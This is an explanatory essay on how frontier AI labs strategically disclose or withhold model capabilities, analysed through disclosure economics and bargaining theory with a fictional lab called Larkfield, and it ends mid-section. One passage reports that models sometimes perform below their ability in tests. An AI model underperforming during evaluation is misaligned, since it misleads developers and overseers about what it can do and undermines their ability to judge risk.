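# How AI labs use disclosure of model capabilities as bargaining power

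## What does it mean for a lab to disclose a capability strategically?

Strategic disclosure means choosing what to reveal about a model, to whom and when, partly to influence others' decisions. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually know what a new model can do well before anyone else, because they run the first tests, often on models that nobody outside the company can use. They then decide which results to publish, which to show privately to a government or customer, and which to withhold. These decisions can be worth a great deal to the company because lawmakers, buyers and competitors act on what they hear. The term covers silence as well as announcements, and it does not imply wrongdoing, since a company can time a disclosure carefully and still tell the truth.

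A capability is a task that a system can perform, together with how competently it performs the task under specific conditions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define the word roughly this way in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account, on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". On that account, a chatbot that refuses to write an attack on a bank's network may still be able to write one, and a chatbot that produced one working attack in a thousand attempts has not shown that it can do so reliably. Someone told only that a model "can hack a bank" doesn't learn how often the attack works, with which tools, at what cost or with how much human help.

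A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable general-purpose models. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, California's law on these companies, SB 53, counts a model as "frontier" if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Both thresholds measure scale rather than what a model can do.

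### Why the developer knows more

Bengio and colleagues report that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. In August 2025, AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* gave the example of an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but would not be available to the public for months. In November 2026, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NDTV Profit's summary of that reporting, *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, both companies held unreleased models that significantly exceeded their public ones.

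Anyone can pay to use a public model and test it, but outsiders can't do this with a model in internal deployment, meaning that the developer uses it in its own work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the circular problem this creates for regulators. To show that a law applies to an internal system, a regulator needs facts about the system's training, abilities and uses, but it has no authority to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. SB 53 does require large developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, but the developers write these summaries themselves.

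Developers also control the tests. They know which safety problems came up during training and how the model scored on internal evaluations, and they keep much of this information private. Ezell and Bucknall point out in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* that firms control how risk information is produced as well as who sees it, and that they may have incentives to preclude, conceal or distort it. A firm can preclude risk information by not running a test, which leaves it with no result to conceal.

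Even an outsider with access may miss what a model can do, because drawing out its full ability takes a lot of computing. Most tests limit the number of tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) that it may use on a task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models while raising that limit in steps. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. On narrow cybersecurity tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the most advanced models from roughly 2 hours to 14. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it on fewer than 30 million tokens. A score that is still rising when the tokens run out is therefore a lower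 bound on the model's ability. On a set of healthcare questions, however, every model's score levelled off within its usual token limit.

Tokens are only one of many settings that affect a model's performance. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate how small handicaps might compound: if nine separate choices, such as an older model, no tools or a plain prompt, each preserved 90 per cent of performance, about 39 per cent would remain (0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39). They warn that real settings interact, so the figure is only illustrative. The developer knows the good settings, pays less for computing than outsiders do and can switch off the model's refusals. But it may still not know the model's maximum ability. Bengio and colleagues note that models sometimes perform below their ability in tests, which can mislead their developers too.

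A few organisations outside the labs get closer than the rest:

- AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before their release. It is not a regulator, as the trade body techUK (2024) stressed in the institute's early days, and the decision to release stays with the developer.
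- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is its US counterpart, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and its agreements allow for classified testing.
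- METR is a non-profit evaluator. In February and March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

Outside evaluators depend on the labs' cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the terms of that cooperation unusually openly. The companies had no right to approve the final text, but each could redact its own non-public information or withdraw without public notice. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it judged neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. An evaluator's finding is therefore much better evidence than a lab's own word, but readers can infer little from what an evaluator's report omits.

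### What a lab can choose to show

A lab whose model has a new capability can choose whether and how to disclose it. The options differ most in how much the audience can verify.

| Choice | Who learns what | Can they check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a benchmark score (a mark on a standard set of tasks) | Everyone learns a number; rivals learn what they have to beat | Yes, if the model and the test settings are public |
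| Publish a system card (the developer's report on a model's tests, abilities and risks) | Everyone learns the findings that the developer selected | In part, once outsiders can use the model |
| Give a demonstration | Viewers learn that the model did something at least once | Rarely, unless the viewers set the task and see the failures |
| Publish a finished result, such as a proof | Specialists get the result itself | The result, yes; how the lab got it, no |
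| Brief a government privately | Chosen officials learn details that the public does not | Only if they also get the model or the raw evidence |
| Give selected partners access (restricted release) | Partners learn how the model does on their own work | Partners can; everyone else relies on their reports |
| Leak | Journalists, then everyone, get fragments | Hardly ever, and the source's motive is unclear |
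| Announce and withhold | Everyone learns that the lab says the capability exists | No, unless the lab adds results or an outside tester |
| Say nothing | Outsiders can only guess | There is no claim to check |

A benchmark score is often less solid than it looks. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that a capability claim without its test settings describes only a test configuration. They audited academic papers that evaluate language models, and of those that covered "reasoning" models (which can work through a problem in writing before answering), only 21.2 per cent said anywhere in the full text whether that feature was on. The audit covered academics rather than companies, but the problem also applies to critics of the labs. A sceptic who announces that "AI cannot do this" after testing a cheap model with its reasoning off makes the same mistake as an advertiser, but understates what AI can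 do instead of overstating it. The labs have also become less open. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose and whose average score fell from 58 to 40 over its two latest releases.

Finished results have become far more important as models have improved. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, citing Axios, reports that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with an unreleased Claude model, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove results on hundreds of other problems. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, so the lab can show a real ability without giving others anything they could copy or misuse. But they can't tell from the proof how many attempts failed, what the computing cost, or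 how much humans contributed.

Labs often combine several disclosure choices. OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in 2019 and released it in stages. Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model before release and reported a marked leap in hacking ability. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) cites this case as proof that such reporting is feasible. It recommends giving summaries to the public and sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties. This keeps secrets from competitors, but it asks the public to trust whoever received the detail.

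A leak counts as a lab's strategic disclosure only if there is evidence that the lab authorised it. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the people who talked to Axios were trying to stop their employers, help them, or neither.

### Who is listening

Governments use news about capabilities to decide what to regulate and what to buy. Customers want to know whether a product will do their work and whether it will embarrass them. Recruits like to join the leading company, though some will avoid one whose work frightens them. The public responds to the news by voting, complaining and subscribing.

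Companies mostly tell investors good news about AI. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, examined more than 7,800 company filings on AI with the US securities regulator and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. The sample covers companies in general, so it is better evidence about corporate reporting than about any one lab.

Boasting about a capability can spur a rival on or discourage it. Research reviewed in *Information Hazards in AI Races* suggests that a developer that overestimates a competitor may put too much into capability and too little into safety, while one that learns it is hopelessly behind may give up the race, which lowers the risk.

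A public disclosure reaches all of these groups at once. Charnock and colleagues give the realistic example of a developer revealing how much of its computing now goes to internal models. Overseers could use the figure to judge how fast the company is automating its own research, but competitors could take it as a reason to speed up theirs.

Suppose a lab named Larkfield announces that an unreleased model has found a way to take over the software that runs water-treatment plants. The national cyber agency calls the next morning because it wants to find such flaws before anyone else does. But after the same announcement, a water company that was about to buy Larkfield's office assistant puts the purchase on hold because its board no longer wants the firm's products anywhere near its pumps.

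Disclosure can have another drawback, which comes from the lab's own commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety policies of twelve developers. Nine of the policies contained capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer promises stronger protections. OpenAI's policy, for example, ruled out deploying a model that reached its "High" level until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. When a lab with such a policy advertises a dangerous skill, it invites the question of whether it has kept its promise.

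### A test for leverage

Attention is easy to mistake for power. Leverage, in the sense that matters here, is the ability to get better terms because the other side would lose more without a deal. A disclosure gave a lab leverage, and the lab used it successfully, if three things are true:

1. There is a dispute or negotiation, with an identifiable other side and terms that are still open.
2. The disclosure changes what the other side loses if there is no deal.
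3. The terms then move.

Suppose the cyber agency was already negotiating with Larkfield. The agency wanted to use the model for any purpose, and Larkfield wanted limits. Before the announcement, the agency could have bought something similar elsewhere, and walking away would have cost it perhaps £1 million in delay. Now no other supplier can find these flaws, so the agency estimates its loss at £20 million and accepts the limits. All three conditions hold. If a competitor had offered an equally good model the following week, the loss would have shrunk again and the second condition would have failed, however impressive the announcement. If the agency had still rejected the limits, Larkfield would have gained nothing from its stronger bargaining position. The water company now minds less if the sale falls through, so Larkfield's bargaining position with that customer is weaker.

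The third condition is the hardest to establish. Terms also change because a court rules, a minister resigns or a budget runs out, so a concession that follows an announcement may have another cause. The evidence would be stronger if the other side cited the capability as its reason, or treated a supplier that lacked the capability worse in the same dispute.

The test does not depend on motive. Larkfield's engineers may truly fear for the water supply, the announcement may get the flaws repaired, and the sales department may be delighted, all at the same time. Labs can also have mixed motives for staying silent. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies have legitimate reasons to say little about their training data, such as security and intellectual property, but that the same silence can conceal the use of unlicensed material. Because a sincere warning can be lucrative, profiting from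 a disclosure does not prove that a lab made it for profit. Evidence about motive has to come from elsewhere, such as internal documents or what the lab did when it expected candour to cost it money.

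## When does a lab gain by revealing a capability, and when by keeping quiet?

Economists who studied disclosure by ordinary sellers and listed companies concluded that the answer depends mainly on whether the audience can check a claim. If buyers can check it and disclosure is free, a lab gains by revealing almost anything, because buyers assume a silent lab is hiding bad news. A lab may do better by keeping quiet if disclosure is expensive, if buyers can't tell whether the lab has any evidence to disclose, or if the news would attract a regulator or help a competitor.

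An example can show how much each of these conditions matters. Suppose that many labs, including Larkfield, each have a new AI model whose capability is a number from 0 to 100, all equally likely. Each lab knows its own number, but buyers don't. Buyers pay a price equal to the capability they expect on average, which is 50 for a product they know nothing about. A lab can stay silent, but it can't lie, because buyers can check any number it reveals.

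### Why buyers read silence as bad news

Suppose that at first only the labs above 80 reveal their numbers. Buyers then know that a silent lab is somewhere between 0 and 80, and pay 40 for its product. A lab at 70 can do better by revealing, and so can every other silent lab above 40. Once they do, the silent labs average 20, so the labs between 20 and 40 reveal too, and buyers then pay only 10 for a silent lab's product. To find where this stops, let T be the lowest number that any lab reveals. Buyers pay T/2 for a silent lab's product, and the lab at T must earn the same whether it reveals or stays silent, so T = T/2. Only T = 0 satisfies that, so every lab reveals.

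Economists call this unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained it with a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. If a seller who may not lie says the box holds at least six apples, buyers can conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Grossman showed that the argument also applies to a monopolist, which matters here because a lab may be the only one with a new capability for a while. If the theory held exactly, a law against lying would make mandatory disclosure unnecessary.

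Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable, so the salesman withholds nothing. This requires that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know" as well as the data. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few results, and found an outcome in which the salesman always shows the most favourable ones. A lab that runs 20 benchmarks and publishes three is in a similar position. If the scores were independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the best three would average about 90. A buyer can allow for this if they know about the other 17, but will otherwise pay too much.

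People are less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), senders revealed their quality less often than the theory predicts because receivers inferred too little from silence. In the example, if buyers kept paying silent labs 50, every lab whose product was worth less than 50 would stay silent and receive on average 25 more than its product was worth.

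Senders may also fail to think enough steps ahead. Revealing benefits a lab at 10 only after every lab above 12.5 has revealed, which takes three earlier rounds of the argument. *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2025) reports an experiment designed to test this explanation. Players decided one after another in some versions, and disclosure was cheap in some, because both changes reduce the foresight players need.

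### What a cost of disclosure changes

Revealing a capability in a way others can check usually has a cost, such as paying an outside tester or taking staff and computing away from other work. Robert Verrecchia added such a cost to the theory in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). Suppose it is 10 for every lab. A lab at the threshold T now keeps T − 10 if it reveals and T/2 if it stays silent. These are equal at T = 20, so labs below 20 stay silent and buyers pay them 10 each. When quality is evenly spread, the threshold is twice the cost (Suijs, *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*, 1999). At a cost of 50 or more, nobody reveals anything.

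Disclosure leaves the labs as a group worse off. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that it changes how much each lab receives but not the average price buyers pay. In the example, the average price stays at 50, but 80 per cent of the labs spend 10 each to reveal their results, so labs keep an average of 42. Before they knew their own results, all of them would have gained from a binding promise never to reveal. Without one, the strong labs reveal as soon as the results come in.

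### When a lab may have nothing to reveal

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers one explanation for why managers hold back forecasts that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. Investors can't be sure that the managers have a forecast, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

Suppose disclosure is free again, but only 100 of 200 labs have tested their AI models, and the others can't prove that they haven't. The 100 untested labs average 50. Because the tested labs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, about T of them fall below T, and those average T/2. The price of silence is the average across both groups, and it has to equal T:

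(100 × 50 + T × T/2) / (100 + T) = T

This simplifies to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, so T is about 41. Tested labs whose products are worth less than 41 stay silent, and buyers pay them 41 for products worth about 21 on average. Of the 141 silent labs, 41 are hiding their test results. The other 100 are honest, but they get 9 less than the average value of their products because buyers can't tell them apart from the labs hiding results.

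### When the best results are also dangerous

So far a higher number has always been better for the lab. But a capability that impresses buyers may also alarm a regulator. Suppose there are 100 labs, all with evidence that they can reveal for free, and that revealing anything above 80 brings restrictions that cost the lab 60. A lab at 100 would keep only 40. If silence pays more than that, every lab above 80 keeps quiet, and so does every lab below the threshold T. The 20 dangerous labs average 90 and the T weak ones average T/2, so

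(20 × 90 + T × T/2) / (20 + T) = T

or T² + 40T − 3,600 = 0, which gives a T of about 43. Since 43 is more than 40, even the best lab does prefer silence, as the calculation assumed. The labs that reveal are the middling ones, from 43 to 80.

Labs with weak models and labs with dangerous ones now both stay silent. Buyers pay a silent lab 43, which looks like the price of a mediocre product, but 20 of the 63 silent labs, nearly a third, are above 80, compared with a fifth of all labs. A regulator that looked only at the average would miss this high share of dangerous labs.

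This pattern comes from Alfred Wagenhofer's 1990 work on firms facing an opponent, such as a competitor that will act against them if it learns they are doing well. Suijs notes that full disclosure is also always possible in Wagenhofer's theory. If buyers were certain that silence meant zero, a lab at 80 would rather reveal and keep 20 than get nothing. With the numbers above, the tipping point is where buyers pay a silent lab about 26. If they start by paying less, labs reveal one after another until all have done so. If they start by paying more, the price settles at 43.

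Suijs then added a fixed cost of disclosure to the setting with an opponent and found that full disclosure became impossible, however small the cost. Even universal silence is possible. In the example, suppose that disclosure costs 10 and that the regulator acts against any lab it expects to be above a threshold between 50 and 60. If that action costs the lab at least 40, all the labs can stay silent. Without the regulator, disclosure would have to cost at least 50 for all of them to stay silent. Suijs also found cases in which firms with poor results pay to publish them so that the opponent leaves them alone. A lab with a weak AI model might likewise pay for a test to prove that the model isn't dangerous.

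### Claims that nobody can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of direct communication into two groups. In those that follow Grossman and Milgrom, people can withhold information but can't lie. In the other group, called cheap talk, people can say anything without penalty and the listener can't check it. If every lab wants only the highest price and buyers can't check its number, every lab will claim 100, so buyers will ignore the claims and pay 50.

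Cheap talk can still be informative if the two sides want partly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that the speaker then in effect reports only a range containing the true value. Suppose Larkfield advises the national cyber agency on how strongly to defend against its new AI model. The agency wants the strength of its defences to match the model's capability, while Larkfield would like them 10 points stronger. Each considers defences that are too strong for its liking as bad as ones that are equally too weak. Larkfield can't credibly give an exact number, because if the agency believed it, Larkfield would overstate the capability by 10 points, but it can credibly say "low" or "high".

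Suppose the line between "low" and "high" is at a. The agency responds to "low" with defences of a/2 and to "high" with (a + 100)/2, the middle of each range. A lab exactly on the line wants a + 10, and it will be honest only if the two responses are equally far from that. So a + 10 must equal their midpoint, a/2 + 25, which gives a = 30. If Larkfield wanted defences 25 points stronger, the line would fall to 0 and its advice would be worthless. Sobel and Crawford found that, in general, talk becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike. A lab that calls its new system "a step change" may therefore be as precise as it can be while still being believed.

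A lab can also back up a claim by doing something that would be more expensive for a lab whose claim was false. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how education could work in this way if it is harder for less able workers to get, even if it teaches them nothing useful. Suppose a lab could raise its price from 20 to 80 by convincing buyers that it is strong, a gain of 60. An advertising campaign that costs any lab 30 wouldn't show that a lab is strong, because a weak lab would also pay 30 to gain 60. But suppose the lab promises to pay 120 if its AI model fails an agreed task. A strong lab whose model fails one time in ten expects to pay 12. A weak one whose model fails six times in ten expects to pay 72, more than it could gain, so it won't make the promise.

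Grossman studied warranties of this kind for products whose quality is hard to describe but whose breakdowns are easy to observe. In the simplest version, the buyer can't affect whether the product breaks down. That condition is hard to meet with an AI model, which may fail because the customer gave it poor instructions.

*Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026) argues that ordinary publicity has become an even weaker signal, because generative AI lets any company produce a sophisticated account of its technology at about the same low cost, whatever the technology can do. Wen and Guo cite one estimate that in about 10.8 per cent of quarterly observations of US public companies, talk about AI far exceeded investment in it. They check companies' claims against patents, specialist recruitment and computing equipment, which are harder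 to fake. Their evidence concerns listed companies in general. A frontier lab has plenty of computing equipment, which doesn't show that a particular new model can do what the lab claims.

### Showing a capability can give it away

In 1962 Kenneth Arrow described a difficulty in selling information, now called Arrow's information paradox. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Suppose Larkfield offers to sell the cyber agency details of the flaw its AI model found in water-treatment software. The agency won't pay much for a vague description, and an exact one would let its engineers repair the flaw without paying Larkfield.

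James Anton and Dennis Yao analysed a partial solution in *The Sale of Ideas* (2002). The seller gives away part of the idea, which the buyer is free to use, and charges for the rest. Giving up something it could have sold makes the seller's claim about the rest more believable. If Larkfield had found ten flaws, it could hand over two and negotiate a price for the other eight. Anton and Yao found that the seller's wealth strongly affects whether this works and how much the seller earns, because a seller with money can offer compensation if the rest turns out to be worthless.

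The paradox is less serious for labs that sell access to an AI model than for most inventors, because customers can try the product without learning how it works. It is more serious when buyers want the output itself, as with a software flaw, or when the secret is a training method. Even a bare announcement can help competitors, because once they know a goal is reachable, they can spend money on it with less fear of wasting it.

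*The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* examines this problem for a firm that has found a cheaper way to produce something. When its only rival learns of the innovation, the rival expects tougher competition, which discourages it from producing. But the rival can also copy part of the innovation, which lowers its own costs and encourages it to produce more. In the simplest market, where the two firms each choose how much to produce and demand falls linearly as price rises, the rival's output responds twice as strongly to its own costs as to the innovator's. Disclosure therefore makes the rival cut back only if it can copy less than half of the saving.

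The subject of the news also matters. Smith separates news of a firm's own technical progress, which tends to make competitors produce less, from news of strong demand, which attracts them. A lab that announces record sales of a coding assistant may invite more competition than one that announces a better assistant, provided others can't easily copy the improvement. Smith also describes Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton's analysis of a company that fears a new competitor. If the competitor will probably enter the market anyway, the company may as well reveal its good news and please its investors. It has more reason to keep quiet if the competitor is hesitating. By that reasoning, keeping demand secret does little to protect a frontier lab from rivals already committed to the same market.

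### What rivals do about safety

A competitor that learns of a new capability may also change how carefully it works. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, studies this with a model in which several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level, then chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity.

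Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can barely overtake it by cutting its own safety to s − Δ. Winning is then worth s − Δ to the second team, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the fraction of the prize's value it loses if the leader wins. The second team stays behind only if s is no more than Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. The larger the lead, the more careful the leader can be.

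Armstrong and colleagues concluded that danger increases as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The two-team case shows where the increase comes from. The table gives the average chance that the winner's AI avoids disaster when skill is spread evenly across its range. The first column compares the largest possible gap in skill with the advantage a team would gain by dropping all its safety work.

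| Largest skill gap | Enmity (e) | No team knows any skill level | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as important | 1 | 25% | 17% | 17% |
| Half as important | 0.5 | 50% | 22% | 33% |
| Twice as important | 1 | 100% | 67% | 58% |

Labs already know roughly how good their own AI models are, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Much of the danger appears when teams learn their own skill, before they tell rivals. Telling rivals makes no difference in the first row, reduces the danger in the second and increases it in the third. The theory therefore doesn't support a general rule that labs should hide their capabilities from each other for safety.

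Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager compared the same three states of knowledge, but allowed for races in which the team that is slightly ahead may still lose. They found that when capabilities are revealed, teams that discover a wide gap between them can be safer, while teams that discover they are close take more risks. Races were usually more dangerous when a small lead was more likely to decide the winner.

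Both theories describe a single contest with one winner, in which the teams believe what they learn about each other. Real labs release one model after another and have good reason to doubt their competitors' boasts. Neither theory covers exaggerated claims, which could make a close race look hopeless or a hopeless race look close.

### Where AI labs don't fit the theory

The assumption that the audience can check a claim fails most seriously. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defends it for company managers because they learn about their firms from budgets, which they could show to others. A lab's equivalent would be its test logs, which outsiders seldom see in full. Many claims are also too vague to test. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A lab's claim that a model is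 its "most capable yet" is closer to the doctor's claim.

A lab's claims about an AI model become easier to check once the model goes on sale, because customers will find out what it can do. A lab that expects this has less reason to exaggerate. A model used only inside the lab may never be tested this way. Unravelling should therefore work best for products that are about to be released and worst for systems that labs keep to themselves, unless the lab can prove a capability without releasing the model.

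The theory also treats which labs have evidence as fixed, whereas a real lab can choose not to run a test. A rule that made more labs run the test would help even if it didn't make them publish the results. In the earlier example, half of the labs had been tested, and tested labs below 41 could stay silent because buyers couldn't distinguish them from untested ones. If 90 per cent had been tested, the threshold would fall to about 24, because buyers would have less reason to think a silent lab was untested.

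A single number from 0 to 100 is also too simple. Suijs points out that the private information in the theory can represent a firm's quality or its costs, but not both at once. Larkfield's announcement was good news to the cyber agency and bad news to the water company, and one number can't capture both. Smith mentions that Verrecchia's approach is commonly criticized for assuming a fixed cost of disclosure. This criticism applies strongly to labs, since a more dangerous capability is usually riskier to demonstrate.

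Companies reveal more bad news than these theories can explain. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. Labs could have the same reasons for describing their AI models' failures in system cards, so publishing an unflattering result isn't proof of unusual honesty.

Finally, a lab may not know how capable its own model is. If weak test settings lead Larkfield to believe its model is at 60 when it is at 90, Larkfield will reveal 60 in good faith. Buyers will then pay too little, and the regulator will have no reason to step in.

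## How does a demonstrated capability become bargaining power?

A demonstrated capability gives a lab bargaining power by making a deal more valuable or by leaving the other side worse off without one. A lab selling to many small buyers earns whatever they think its product is worth, but its terms with one large customer, such as a government, depend on what each side could do without the other.

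### What each side gets from a deal

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how two rational people should expect to divide the gains from cooperating. The answer starts from each side's no-deal payoff, which is what it ends up with if negotiations fail. Nash showed that a few reasonable conditions, such as leaving no shared gain unused, lead to the agreement that makes the product of the two sides' gains as large as possible. If they are dividing money, each side gets its no-deal payoff plus half of what the deal adds:

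lab's share = L + (V − L − G) / 2

Here V is the value of the deal, L is the lab's no-deal payoff and G is the government's.

Suppose Larkfield is negotiating to supply its model to the government, and the deal is worth 100 in total. Without a deal, Larkfield would make 20 from other customers and the government would get 30 from weaker tools. The deal adds 50, which they split equally, so Larkfield gets 20 + 25 = 45 and the government gets 30 + 25 = 55. The product of their gains is 25 × 25 = 625. If Larkfield got 50 instead, the product would be 30 × 20 = 600.

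Larkfield then demonstrates that the model can find unknown flaws in water-treatment software. The deal is now worth 160, because the government could use the model to find flaws elsewhere. The government's no-deal payoff falls to 10, because it knows its water supply is exposed. The table compares this with two cases in which Larkfield's position is weaker.

| Situation | Value of deal | Lab's no-deal payoff | Government's no-deal payoff | Lab gets | Government gets |
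|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the demonstration | 100 | 20 | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| After the demonstration | 160 | 20 | 10 | 85 | 75 |
| A rival has a similar model | 160 | 20 | 70 | 55 | 105 |
| The government can compel access | 160 | 5 | 60 | 52.5 | 107.5 |

The formula simplifies to (V + L − G)/2, so of the 40 that Larkfield gains from the demonstration, 30 comes from the larger deal and 10 from the government's worse alternative. The government also gains 20. If the demonstration had only worsened the government's alternative and left the deal worth 100, Larkfield would have got 55 and the government 45.

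Larkfield loses at least three-quarters of its gain if a rival has a model or the government can compel access. A demonstration therefore gives a lab much power only while substitutes are scarce and coercion is costly. The government's 60 in the last row is what remains after subtracting its legal costs and the loss of the lab's help. If those deductions rose by 40, Larkfield's share would recover to 72.5.

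Nash's model simplifies real negotiations by assuming that the two sides are equally skilled and know each other's preferences. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, finds that the side more afraid of risk gets the smaller share, so a company that couldn't survive a breakdown in talks should expect less than half of the gains. Equal gains also depend on having something like money to divide. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can only barter. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, and gains 12 units of utility while Jack gains 5. A dispute over what a customer may do with a model can be closer to barter than to splitting a sum of money.

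Nash also assumed at first that neither side could harm the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to threats, which change the no-deal payoffs. Suppose the government threatens to bar Larkfield from all public contracts if the talks fail, which would cost Larkfield 15 and the government 5. The no-deal payoffs become 5 and 5, and Larkfield's share falls from 85 to 80. The threat works because it would hurt Larkfield more than the government, but only if Larkfield believes the government would carry it out. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the two sides deal with each other repeatedly.

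### How threats and promises become believable

A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would also hurt the person who makes it. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that people can make such threats believable by giving up their freedom to back down. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

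Publicity can bind a negotiator as the bet does. Schelling describes union leaders who stir up their members before wage talks, so that the employer can see that the leaders would lose their positions if they settled for less. A lab that publicly rules out some use of its model binds itself similarly, since its staff and customers would notice if it gave way. But a government can also bind itself, and if both sides do so, they may be unable to reach a deal that each would have preferred. Schelling adds that visible loopholes weaken a commitment. A lab's promise to withhold a model until its safeguards are "sufficient" has such a loophole if the lab decides what is sufficient.

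Promises need the same support. Schelling points out that companies benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because without it nobody could safely sign a contract with them. In *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966), he explains that a threat must also come with a promise, because the threatened party has to believe that it can avoid the harm by complying. If Larkfield expects the government to punish it whatever it does, it has no reason to give in.

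Schelling warned that an observer can seldom tell whether someone used such a tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident. A public limit may strengthen a lab's position even if the lab set it purely out of conviction.

*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006) argues that Schelling misrepresented how the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam went, because he relied on microeconomics and a narrowly American view of the Cold War. That is a good reason to look for evidence that a threat influenced a particular decision, rather than infer this from his theory alone.

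### Why both sides misstate their strength

So far both sides have known all the numbers. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states that know war is destructive don't settle beforehand. One answer is that each state knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has reasons to misstate them. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, or hide it so that an enemy can't prepare.

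The listener knows this, and may discount even a true warning. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders expected some bluster from Russia, and the warning did little to change their minds. Fearon notes that economists give a similar explanation for expensive lawsuits, in which each side knows things about its own case that the other doesn't.

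Larkfield could lose its deal if the government thinks the demonstration was exaggerated. Suppose Larkfield demands its 85, but the government thinks the deal is still worth only 100. The government would expect to keep 15, which is less than the 30 it believes it could get alone, so it would refuse. If Larkfield was telling the truth, each side would miss out on a gain of 65.

Fearon found that talk alone generally can't solve this problem, but a signal that a weaker state wouldn't want to send can help. Larkfield might let government engineers choose the tests and watch the failures, which a lab with a poor model would want to avoid. Some of these signals are dangerous, however. Mobilising troops shows resolve but also makes retreat harder, and a lab's public ultimatum may do the same.

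Secrecy can also prevent a deal. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances of winning at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Russia repeatedly refused to compromise because it thought Japan wouldn't dare fight.

### When states show secret weapons

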